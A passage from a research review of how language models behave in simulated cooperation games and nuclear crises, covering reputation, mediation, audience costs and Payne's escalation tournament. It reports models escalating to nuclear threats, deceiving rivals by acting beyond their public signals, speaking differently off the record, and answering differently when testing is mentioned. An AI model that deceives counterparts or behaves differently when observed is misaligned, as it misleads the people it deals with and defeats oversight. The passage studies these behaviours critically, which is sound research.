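Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users gradually abandoned models that earned little. They started with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they shifted share toward the models that earned more against the current population, a method from evolutionary biology called replicator dynamics. Under their rule, a model that earns 1 point more than another gains about 10 percent on it at each step. Even a 0.01-point advantage would nearly triple a model's relative share if it lasted for all 1,000 steps.

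The average score in the final population was 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. It fell to 0.02 when nothing was added to the games, because models that cooperated earned less and their share of the population shrank. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this test for reputation, where a player's earnings depend on a whole network of past encounters rather than a single match-up.

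Cooperation rose during this process because players that handled the institution badly became rare, not because any model learned. The test is good evidence that mediation and contracts do not reward defectors, a risk in any scheme that relies on goodwill. The original scores are probably a better guide for a crisis, because two governments may well use models of different quality, and no long series of games would remove the worse model before it could start a war.

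### Why a record of past conduct helped so little

In the reputation version, the incentives were strong enough to make restraint worthwhile, provided that partners treat players with a good record better. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains a player 1 point at once. If later partners punish the player by defecting, the player loses 1 point in each round that the defection stays on record. With an 80 percent chance of each further round and a record that covers three rounds, the expected loss is 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the 1 point gained.

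The models punished defection but did not reliably reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Answering a partner's conduct in kind did not appear among the reasons the models gave in the reputation games, while uncertainty about the other player's intentions appeared in 58 percent of them.

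One weakness of this comparison is that partners lack a history only in the first round, before anyone has seen a defection. By the second round, many players have met a defector and may have become less cooperative towards everyone. The lower rate of cooperation with past cooperators could reflect this general decline in trust rather than a reaction to the partner's good conduct. Also, in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 percent of the time, which left few records of cooperation to reward.

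Scores were lower in all four games when players had information about their partners' partners, which was meant to help them tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the way they presented this information may partly explain the lower scores. The prompt gave the record as a nested list in which the same match could appear several times.

A longer record may also do harm, but the evidence is weaker. Tewolde and colleagues varied its length only in the prisoner's dilemma. With simple reputation, the cooperation score was 0.49 when the record covered two rounds, 0.41 for three and 0.42 for four. With the fuller version, the scores were 0.54, 0.36 and 0.41. Two rounds worked best in both versions, but four were no worse than three. A higher chance of further rounds, which should make a good reputation more valuable, did not help either. In the simple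 version, the score was 0.54 when that chance was 70 percent and 0.32 when it was 90 percent.

Longer records can do much more damage when the same players meet repeatedly. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in repeated games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as players saw more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 percent or higher regardless of how many they saw. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92 percent with two visible rounds to 21 percent with 80.

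To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, one test kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered. A real record can show one early defection, and every retaliation that followed, for dozens of rounds, and the models seem to have continued the pattern they saw. A record is therefore likely to stabilise whatever relationship the players already have. The panel in Payne's nuclear simulation covers five turns, near the short end of the range of record lengths tested in the cooperation experiments.

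Reputation did much better in the stag hunt, a game that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. Average payoffs, out of 5, were 3.67 with nothing added, 4.96 with simple reputation, 4.89 with the fuller version, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the main results. GPT-4o and Qwen gained almost nothing from contracts, perhaps because the additional payments made an easy game look complicated.

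The best institution may therefore depend on what the rivals want. A record of good conduct may be enough to reassure rivals who would each prefer peace but fear an attack, as in the milder version of the security dilemma. It helps much less when each would gain from a successful surprise attack. The players then need an institution that changes the payoff from attacking or makes the decision for them.

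### From abstract games to a crisis

The mediator in *CoopEval* makes the move itself, whereas a government can ignore a diplomat's advice. The equivalent in a crisis would be a government putting its forces under an outside command, with orders to attack if the other side had not also put its forces under that command. Probably no state would agree to this.

In these games, the program collects every fine for breaking a contract, whereas no court can make a state pay for having started a war. Two states could each deposit money with a trusted third party, and a state that attacked would lose its deposit. To work as the contracts in these games do, the deposit would have to be worth more than a successful attack, which would be difficult if the attacker stood to gain a province.

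Tewolde and colleagues left out ordinary cheap talk and a mediator that only recommends moves, because neither should help rational players in a single social dilemma. Language models may behave differently. Cheap talk made them more cooperative in the repeated games run by Lorè and colleagues, so a mediator that could only recommend restraint might also have an effect.

The games also omit much of what makes a crisis dangerous. Every player knows all the payoffs, so players can't bluff about hidden strength and a mediator has nothing to find out. Players can't make threats before moving, and the prompt mentions no armies, territory or casualties. A model that delegates a choice between A0 and A1 might refuse to delegate a decision about a missile strike. Chupilkin's security dilemma game does present the choice as attacking or doing nothing, but it has no mediator or contract.

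These results are therefore strong evidence about the inability to commit, one of the causes of war in Fearon's account, but they don't address private information. They show that language models can usually recognise a good commitment device, design one themselves and use it for selfish reasons. We don't yet know whether they would do so with a military prompt, but this would be fairly easy to test.

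### Mediators that can only talk

Several studies have used language models as facilitating mediators, mostly in legal, commercial and workplace disputes. Of these, *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an international crisis. It used 40 fictional disputes based on real conflicts, five from each of eight areas, one of them international. Copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, each with private priorities and a fallback if the talks failed. After each statement, a mediating model decided whether to speak. The talks ended when everyone agreed, a party walked out or 100 turns had passed.

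Their main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. If the parties reach an agreement score of 0.40 on their own and 0.55 with a mediator, the mediator has removed 0.15 of the remaining 0.60, or 25 percent. The eight models they tested as mediators removed 26 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.4-mini, removed 34 percent. In the international disputes, the average was 22 percent, and individual mediators ranged from 13 to 34 percent.

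Yun and colleagues chose difficult cases, keeping only disputes that had ended in deadlock in all three trial runs without a mediator. This makes the modest gains more impressive, but it may also inflate some of them. The trial runs served as the baseline for the basic version of each dispute. Some of those deadlocks may have been bad luck, so a new run without a mediator might also have gone better. The other versions, which changed the parties' temperament, culture or strategy, had new baselines.

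Mediators did worst under the conditions in which mediation would matter most in a crisis. Instructions to put self-interest first reduced their gains by 19 to 64 points compared with the basic version. Qwen3-235B, the best mediator in the basic version, had the largest drop, which more than erased its gain of about 56 percent. All the mediators also did worse when both parties were emotionally volatile. Intervening more often did not help, as the two models that intervened most, on nearly a third of turns, were among the least effective.

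An earlier study, *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found an even smaller benefit. It used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the parties and GPT-4.1 as the mediator. It compared talks with no mediator, a simple mediator, and a mediator whose instructions drew on theories of mediation. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose during the talks, each figure averaged over 30 conversations.

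| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Theory-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding the difficult issues | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The theory-based mediator added about 4 points both when the parties were competing and when they were accommodating. It made no difference when they had no set style, and when they were avoiding the difficult issues, agreement rose less with the mediator than without it. That last result could be harmless if the mediator raised disagreements that the parties had been ignoring, since these would have surfaced later anyway. But the experiment ends with the talks, so there is no way to check.

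Both studies use another language model to measure agreement. In *SoCRATES*, that model's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of trained human raters, so the measure seems sound. What the parties say at the end of a conversation may still not reliably predict what they would do afterwards. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 330 Chinese civil disputes in which the mediator proposes a solution that each party can accept or reject. They report signs of surface-level consensus, where parties go along with a solution without being persuaded by it. Beardsley raised a similar concern about mediated agreements between real states.

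Evidence from people is encouraging but indirect. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied arguments between a buyer and a seller over a refund. In a blind comparison, 71 of 106 people preferred an intervention written by GPT-4 to one written by a human novice. In a second experiment, human novices mediated 98 live disputes. Among the half whose timing was most like what a model would have chosen, 11 percent of disputes ended in deadlock, compared with 29 percent for the other half.

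The second result may reflect the disputes more than the mediators. When a conversation is calm, neither the novice nor the model has much reason to step in, so their timing will match, and the dispute will probably end well anyway. Hale and colleagues never let a model mediate a live dispute, and they say this test is needed to judge how well models mediate.

The mediators in *SoCRATES* and *ProMediate* also speak only in front of all the parties. These experiments therefore test whether a model can chair a meeting well, but leave out the confidential contacts that give a mediator an advantage in Hörner and colleagues' theory.

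No published simulation of a military crisis between language models appears to include a mediating agent. Chen and colleagues list one war simulation, WarAgent, among the earlier work they compare with their own, and mark it as having no mediation process. The nearest substitute is the set of international disputes in *SoCRATES*, but the parties there can only talk or walk out. Walking out ends the run, whereas in a crisis a state may start to consider force at that point. So more agreement in such talks would not necessarily mean fewer attacks.

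## Single-decision tests of domestic support and public commitment

None of the games described so far includes a public that can punish a leader for backing down. Domestic politics does appear in a simpler kind of experiment, in which a model reads a vignette (a description of one situation) and makes one decision. Researchers vary several features of the vignette independently and compare the resulting decisions.

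Suppose a vignette has four versions, in which the chance of victory and public support for the war are each either high or low. If the model answers each version equally often, the effect of public support is the average score in the two high-support versions minus the average in the two low-support versions. The chance of victory can't distort this comparison, because it is high in one of the two versions in each pair.

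### Support for the war in *The Prompt War*

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) applied this method to military intervention. He wrote five scenarios that resemble recent conflicts, such as a preemptive war over weapons of mass destruction and an attack on a self-governing island. In each one, the model acts as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and gives a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Each scenario varies seven features with two levels each, which makes 128 versions per scenario and 640 vignettes in total. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each vignette 100 times.

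The average score was 35. The table shows how much the average changed when each feature moved from its low level to its high one. The death figures are forecasts for the first month.

| Feature | Low level | High level | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support for the war | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Probability of victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
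| Invader's military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin says the costs have around half the effect of domestic support and probability of victory, but by these figures their effect is only 22 to 39 percent as large. The ranking also depends on the levels he chose. Military deaths rise at least tenfold between the two levels, while civilian deaths may only double. A wider range of civilian deaths might have had a larger effect.

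Support and a good chance of victory had a much larger effect together than either had alone. The average scores below are calculated from his reported results.

| | Victory unlikely | Victory likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Low support** | 15 | 30 |
| **High support** | 32 | 63 |

The costs also had more effect when support was high. Universal condemnation lowered the score by 12.3 points when the war was popular and 5.6 when it was unpopular. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common assumption that human leaders worry less about costs when the public is behind them. But the effect of likely victory also roughly doubled, from 14.8 to 30.9 points, so the effects of most costs grew little relative to that of victory. The pattern seems better explained by his own suggestion that an unpopular war scores so low that little else matters.

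He then ran one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four other models. The table shows each model's average score and the effects of four features.

| Model | Average score | Domestic support | Likely victory | Condemnation | Closing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +18.7 | −7.7 | −7.6 | +19.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | +24.9 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +6.2 | +3.9 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
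| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | +9.4 | −6.6 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +1.7 |

The results seem less uniform than Chupilkin's phrase "remarkably consistent" suggests. Domestic support raised the score in all five models, but it had the largest effect only in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Condemnation had the largest effect in GPT-4o and Haiku, and a closing window had the largest effect in Sonnet. Sonnet was also less willing to invade when victory was likely.

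Domestic support has less influence in a newer experiment. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 newer models on a shorter vignette with five features. Mentioning testing in the prompt changes the models' answers. When the prompt did not mention it, a high likelihood of success raised willingness to start a war by 1.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much a model's scores typically vary). High civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81, and high domestic support raised it by 0.60. Success had the largest effect in 17 models and civilian casualties in the other three. The new vignette has no detailed scenario and describes each feature only as "low" or "high", so the smaller influence of domestic support may not be due only to the newer models.

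### Support for a war and punishment for a retreat

Chupilkin included domestic support to test whether models respond to audience costs, but his vignettes can't show this because the leader in them has made no threat to back down from.

Public opinion about a war and the audience cost of a retreat can push a leader in opposite directions. Suppose an unpopular war would lower a leader's approval by 20 points, and staying out would not change it. A leader who cares only about approval stays out. But if the leader has publicly promised to fight and would lose 30 points by backing down, the same leader goes to war, although the war is as unpopular as before.

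Chupilkin measured something closer to responsiveness to public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) tested this on members of the Israeli parliament in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They described a crisis and randomly varied what they said the public wanted. The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it. Models may respond to public opinion for other reasons, for example because the prompt makes a popular war sound more justified.

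### A test of audience costs for language models

A direct test would put the model in the role of a leader whose rival has seized a disputed island and refuses to leave, and ask it to choose between attacking and backing down. In the first version, the leader has made no threat. In the second, the leader has privately threatened to retake the island by force. In the third, the leader has made the same threat on television, and the prompt states how far the leader's approval would fall after a retreat.

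The test should use at least two penalty sizes, one smaller than the cost of going to war and one larger. A model that attacks equally often under both is not responding to the size of the penalty, even if it attacks more often than it does without a threat.

The third version also changes both who heard the threat and the penalty for backing down. A fourth version, with a public threat but no stated penalty, would separate the two effects. It would also be fairer to sceptics such as Snyder and Borghard, who question in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) whether leaders are penalised for backing down from public threats, because the prompt would no longer include that penalty.

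Researchers should assign the public threat instead of letting the model decide whether to make it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons systems, explains that only a fairly resolute leader would risk being punished for backing down. If models chose whether to threaten, the ones that did might be those that would have attacked anyway.

A second model should play the rival, read the threat, and then decide whether to leave the island, because the theories also differ about the rival's response.

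| Theory | If the rival refuses to leave, the leader... | The rival... |
|---|---|---|
| Audience costs (Fearon) | attacks more often after a public threat, if the penalty exceeds the cost of war | gives way more often to a public threat |
| Private diplomacy (Kurizaki) | is bound by a public threat but not by a private one | may give way as often to a private threat, because doing so costs it less at home |
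| Reluctance to break one's word | attacks more often after either kind of threat | gives way more often to either kind |
| Scepticism about audience costs | attacks about equally often in every version without a stated penalty | responds similarly to public and private threats |

An experiment with people offers a template for testing the rival's side. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, gave 1,404 Americans a story about a country that wants the United States to give up a military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions the country threatens to remove the base by force, but in every version it does nothing. Respondents judged how likely an attack was before learning the outcome. The threat raised the share who considered an attack likely by 22 percentage points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship.

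When a leader had made an empty threat, the share of respondents who expected the country's own citizens to approve of the leader also fell, by 29 points. Takei and colleagues note that such a comparison mixes penalties for breaking one's word, being belligerent and looking incompetent. A prompt for a language model could specify which of these the public is punishing.

Their experiment did not include private threats. An earlier survey experiment, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), found that both public and private threats made Americans think a country was more likely to stand firm, with a slightly larger effect for public ones.

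Even if a public threat makes the rival more likely to give way, it may not reduce war. Suppose the rival gives way to 40 percent of private threats, and the leader attacks in 30 percent of the remaining cases. War then follows 18 percent of private threats. If the rival gives way to 60 percent of public threats, but the leader attacks in 80 percent of the remaining cases, war follows 32 percent of public threats. The test therefore has to measure both the rival's decision to give way and the leader's decision to attack.

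### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this test on language models. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy at all.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini sticks to a failing choice. The model played an executive dividing $20 million between two divisions of a company. It gave a division that had done badly an average of $4.65 million when the model itself had backed that division earlier and $5.18 million when a predecessor had, so its own earlier choice did not make it more committed.

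In another version, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades and whose reputation, job and stock options were at stake. The model gave that division 69 percent of the money. This version changed many things at once, and the stock options alone might explain the result. Still, the result suggests that a threat made earlier in the prompt may have little effect on a model unless the prompt also describes what the leader stands to lose.

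An audience can also change what a model says. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent in a policy debate publicly endorsed a bill to preserve coalition unity but rejected it off the record. The agent did not have to carry out a threat and faced no penalty for changing its position, so this is evidence about public statements rather than commitment.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o stand in for human participants in three foreign policy experiments. When participants decided alone, the simulated results matched the direction of the human ones in all three. None of the experiments involved an empty threat, but researchers could use the method to repeat Tomz's survey with simulated voters. That would show whether models punish a leader for bluffing, but not whether a model in the leader's position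 would avoid the punishment.

In Payne's nuclear simulation, models threaten each other, but the simulation has no separate public to punish a retreat. Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of 285 conditional threats, and they learned to discount threats from a model that seldom carried them out, which is an effect of reputation.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) applied the single-decision format to a wider set of nuclear questions. Its 151 scenarios cover crisis escalation (76), arms control (25), stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons (25) and deciding whether to build them (25). The model advises a real country, which is one of nine nuclear-armed states in the escalation scenarios and one of 43 to 107 countries in each of the other areas. Eight models answered every prompt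 five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In an escalation scenario, the model can recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of responses recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu AI's GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its responses.

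On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, since some states rely on early nuclear threats. The rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The other five models showed no clear change.

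Models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. All five responses were the same for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent of prompts the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

The benchmark does not vary any of the institutions that might restrain escalation. Its options don't include private signalling or conditional negotiation, and no rival reads the threats a model recommends. Arms control appears as a decision about whether to cooperate, so the scenarios don't show whether an existing agreement would make a crisis less dangerous. Models declined to cooperate between 41 and 72 percent of the time.

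The design also lacks public stakes. Every arms control and weapons-building prompt includes a sentence meant to convey the views of domestic officials, so there is no baseline for estimating that sentence's effect. The sentence also covers officials rather than voters, and leaders face no penalty for breaking a public commitment.

The original prompts forced the models to choose yes or no, and a small follow-up suggests that this hid some willingness to bargain. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an additional choice. On arms control, 14 of 24 responses rejected both cooperation and refusal, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

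### From one answer to a whole crisis

Vignettes are good at showing a model's leanings. Researchers can use them to isolate the effect of one feature, compare models on identical facts and see how stable the answers are. Pozniak and Sania think such tests are useful for narrow tasks but misleading as measures of overall diplomatic judgment.

Bargaining depends on how the other side responds. The benchmark counts a nuclear threat the same way whether it would have persuaded the rival to withdraw or provoked a strike. The model also doesn't have to respond to the consequences of its decision, or reassess a rival that has just broken a promise.

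The rate for one decision also does not give the rate for a whole crisis. If each decision were independent, a model that recommends a nuclear option 10 percent of the time would do so at least once in 65 percent of crises with ten decisions. In a real crisis, earlier decisions affect later ones. A concession after the first decision might end the danger, while an attack might make the next nuclear recommendation much more likely. Estimating the risk therefore requires a simulation in which the rival can respond.

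## Simulated nuclear crises in which signals, messages and memory are built in

Rivera and colleagues ran an early simulation in which each side's choices affected what its rivals did next. Eight nations played for 14 days and could send any number of messages each day, privately to one other nation or publicly to all. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. The table shows the neutral runs. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

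| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases could have been due to chance. The largest increase was GPT-3.5's, from 10.2 to 26.0. The score also depends on how many actions a model takes. Llama-2-Chat's score stayed low because it took fewer than half as many actions as Claude 2.0, even though a far larger share of its actions was violent.

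In one run, GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. Its stated reasoning resembles Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state fights a growing rival before the rival becomes too strong. Red and Purple could exchange messages throughout, but no message could have bound Purple not to use its new weapons.

Nations could send messages in all of these runs, but Rivera and colleagues also ran a small check without messages, reported in an appendix. They deleted the message action from the list of moves and from the instructions, then ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 ten times each from the neutral start. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models.

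This is a real test of a message channel. It found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a useful one. If scores varied as much in the runs without messages as in the runs with them, a change would have had to exceed about a fifth of the average score to be significant for GPT-3.5, about a third for GPT-4 and about half for Claude 2.0. The neutral start also has no crisis for messages to resolve. Even without messages, nations could still show rivals something about their intentions by opening peace negotiations, forming alliances or going to arbitration.

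Two further checks limited what the nations knew about each other, one by removing the history of their relations and the other the list of past actions. Neither changed the average score significantly. In the second check, the nations still received a daily summary of what had happened, so they had some record of past conduct.

### A public signal and a private action

Payne gave rivals much more information with which to judge each other. His players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

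On every turn, a model first assesses the crisis, including how far it can believe its rival, and predicts the rival's next move. It then issues a public signal that states its intended move and may include a conditional threat. It chooses its actual move separately, and the rules let that move differ from the signal without penalty.

On the next turn, the rival sees the signal and the action side by side in a panel that covers the last five turns. A second, longer-lasting memory records major betrayals, which are nuclear-level actions that went far beyond the declared intention. A betrayal loses about 15 percent of its weight each turn, so about a fifth remains after ten turns. No similar rule preserves the memory of kept promises.

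The program also causes accidents. When a player chooses any nuclear-level move, even an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the program has a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher. It tells only that player that the move was an accident.

Payne varied the models, the side each one played and the crisis scenario. The signals, the memory and the accident rule were the same in every game, so his results show how models used these features but not how the features affected play.

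### How far the models climbed

The table shows how many times each model reached each of four thresholds on the 30-rung ladder. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
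| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

Tactical weapons are aimed at military targets in the theatre of war, and strategic weapons are aimed at the enemy's homeland and cities. All three models treated a strategic attack as a much graver step than a tactical one. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

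A 95 percent figure from these games has circulated with two meanings. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a release from Payne's university, King's College London, gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and says that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common". Payne's paper also reports the figure this way, but later says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) says that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him saying so.

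Both figures can be correct, because 95 percent is 20 of 21 games in each case. Of the 42 sides, 41 reached nuclear signalling, so only one game had a side that did not. Only 32 sides reached 450, so tactical use looks less common when counted by player, but a game counts if either side reached that level. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond nuclear signalling, so if the figure for tactical use is right, at least one side reached 450 or higher in every other game.

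The label "tactical use" is still too strong. The rungs at 850 and 950 count as 450 or more, but they are threats to destroy cities, which a player can make without having fired anything. Payne notes that on three occasions players made such threats before any nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which nobody later used a nuclear weapon, 17 games, or 81 percent, would have involved actual use. An accident can also turn a nuclear threat at 350 into a nuclear strike at 450, so some of the strikes may have been unintended.

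The rules reward nuclear use as well. The side on the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, but until one side uses a nuclear weapon, the program scores a threat against cities as an ordinary nuclear threat, at 350. A player can get the full benefit of the top rungs only after one side has crossed the tactical threshold.

### Eight concessions that nobody made

Eight of the 30 moves are conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9 percent. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never gave anything up.

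Payne's two explanations are that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, and that the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. Either could be true, but the design of the game is a simpler explanation.

A concession puts a player on a lower rung, which costs it territory, and losing enough territory ends the game. A game can also end in surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in a settlement. One of the eight moves is to propose a ceasefire, but the rival has no way to accept it. In Fearon's terms, there may be a bargain that both sides would prefer to war, but the game gives them no way to agree to it.

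The scenarios also give yielding serious consequences. In one, three allies are watching and will reconsider their security commitments if the player backs down. In two others, retreat by the declining power sets off challenges around the world. These onlookers exist only in the prompt and never act, but they are the kind of audience that makes a leader fight over something small. The other four scenarios have no such onlookers, and no model made a concession in those either, so the audience can't fully explain the lack of concessions. In League and Dawson's wargame, where the models had no assigned goals and wrote their own moves, they found ways out of the crisis.

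### What the signals were used for

Payne counts a signal as matched if the action falls within 50 points of it on the ladder.

| Model | Matched | Action went further than the signal | Action fell short of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's signals matched 84 percent of its actions below 200, but only 27 percent of those between 200 and 500 and 40 percent of those above 500. In nearly all the mismatches above 200, Claude went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built trust at low stakes to exploit it at high ones.

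Part of that pattern comes from how he measures it. The rungs are close together at the bottom of the ladder and far apart at the top. A player that announced limited sanctions (20) and then shelled its neighbour (60) would count as having kept its word, while one that announced nuclear signalling (125) and moved tactical weapons forward (175) would not. He also sorts the turns by the severity of the action, and severe actions are more likely than mild ones to exceed what the player announced, even if the player isn't following any plan.

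The models' private reasoning is better evidence of intent. Before one nuclear escalation, Claude wrote that its rival would probably "expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and that the attack would exploit this mistake. Payne reasonably quotes the passage as an example of cunning, but it refers to Claude's earlier conduct rather than its latest signal, which the rival could not yet see. A false signal in this game can mislead the rival only on later turns, by adding to the record that shapes its expectations.

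GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise is a less convincing case of deception, because the model chose the move it had signalled. In a scenario about the survival of its regime, it signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but then fought conventionally. On turn 19 it signalled and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident raised to full nuclear war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for not following through.

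Signals could also alarm a rival. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on turn 4 of a scenario about fear of a first strike. It cited the other side's signals of a final nuclear warning on three consecutive turns, which it interpreted as cover for preparations to attack. The scenario had already stated that an attack was coming, so the signals may only have confirmed this. Still, this is a clear example of information from a signalling channel making a crisis worse.

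### A reputation for restraint, or for empty threats

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Payne argues that its rivals learned to trust its restraint and took advantage of it. If so, the panel of past conduct did harm by helping aggressive players identify safe targets. The result was milder in the earlier games with abstract payoffs, where models seldom rewarded a partner's good record.

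The rivals' ratings of GPT-5.2 don't fit this account very well. On each turn, players judged whether the other side followed through on its stated objectives. They rated GPT-5.2 highly credible 51 percent of the time, the highest rate of the three models, and Payne takes this to mean that they trusted its passivity. But that figure combines 67 percent in games with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 did carry out threats, with 43 percent in games without one, where it was passive. The 43 percent is slightly lower than Claude's 46 percent.

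Claude's comments suggest that it saw GPT-5.2 as a bluffer. In one game it wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered" after two empty nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats in the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often did much less than it had threatened. So it may be empty threats, rather than restraint, that invite attack. Telling the two apart would require a player that held back without making threats, but none of the three models played that way.

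GPT-5.2 might also have lost to a rival with no memory. Under the scoring rule, a player that stays on low rungs loses territory to any player on a higher rung.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. The evidence is one game for each model against itself.

| Pairing | Mutual credibility | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
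| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility went nuclear first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The games also used different scenarios, and only Gemini's had a deadline. Claude's game shows that two players who believe each other can still escalate quickly, but not that their belief caused the escalation.

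### How rivals responded to threats

Payne reports several counts of how often a rival de-escalated on the turn after a nuclear move or a threat.

| What the first player did | Cases | Rival de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action | 268 | 25% |
| Action at 450 or higher, main text | Not given | 18% |
| Action at 450 or higher, appendix | 28 | 14% |
| Conditional threat | 285 | 27% |

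Payne does not explain why the two figures for actions at 450 or higher differ. In the paper, the 25 percent covers all nuclear-level actions, including signalling, but his summary applies it to tactical nuclear use, and Axios repeats the error.

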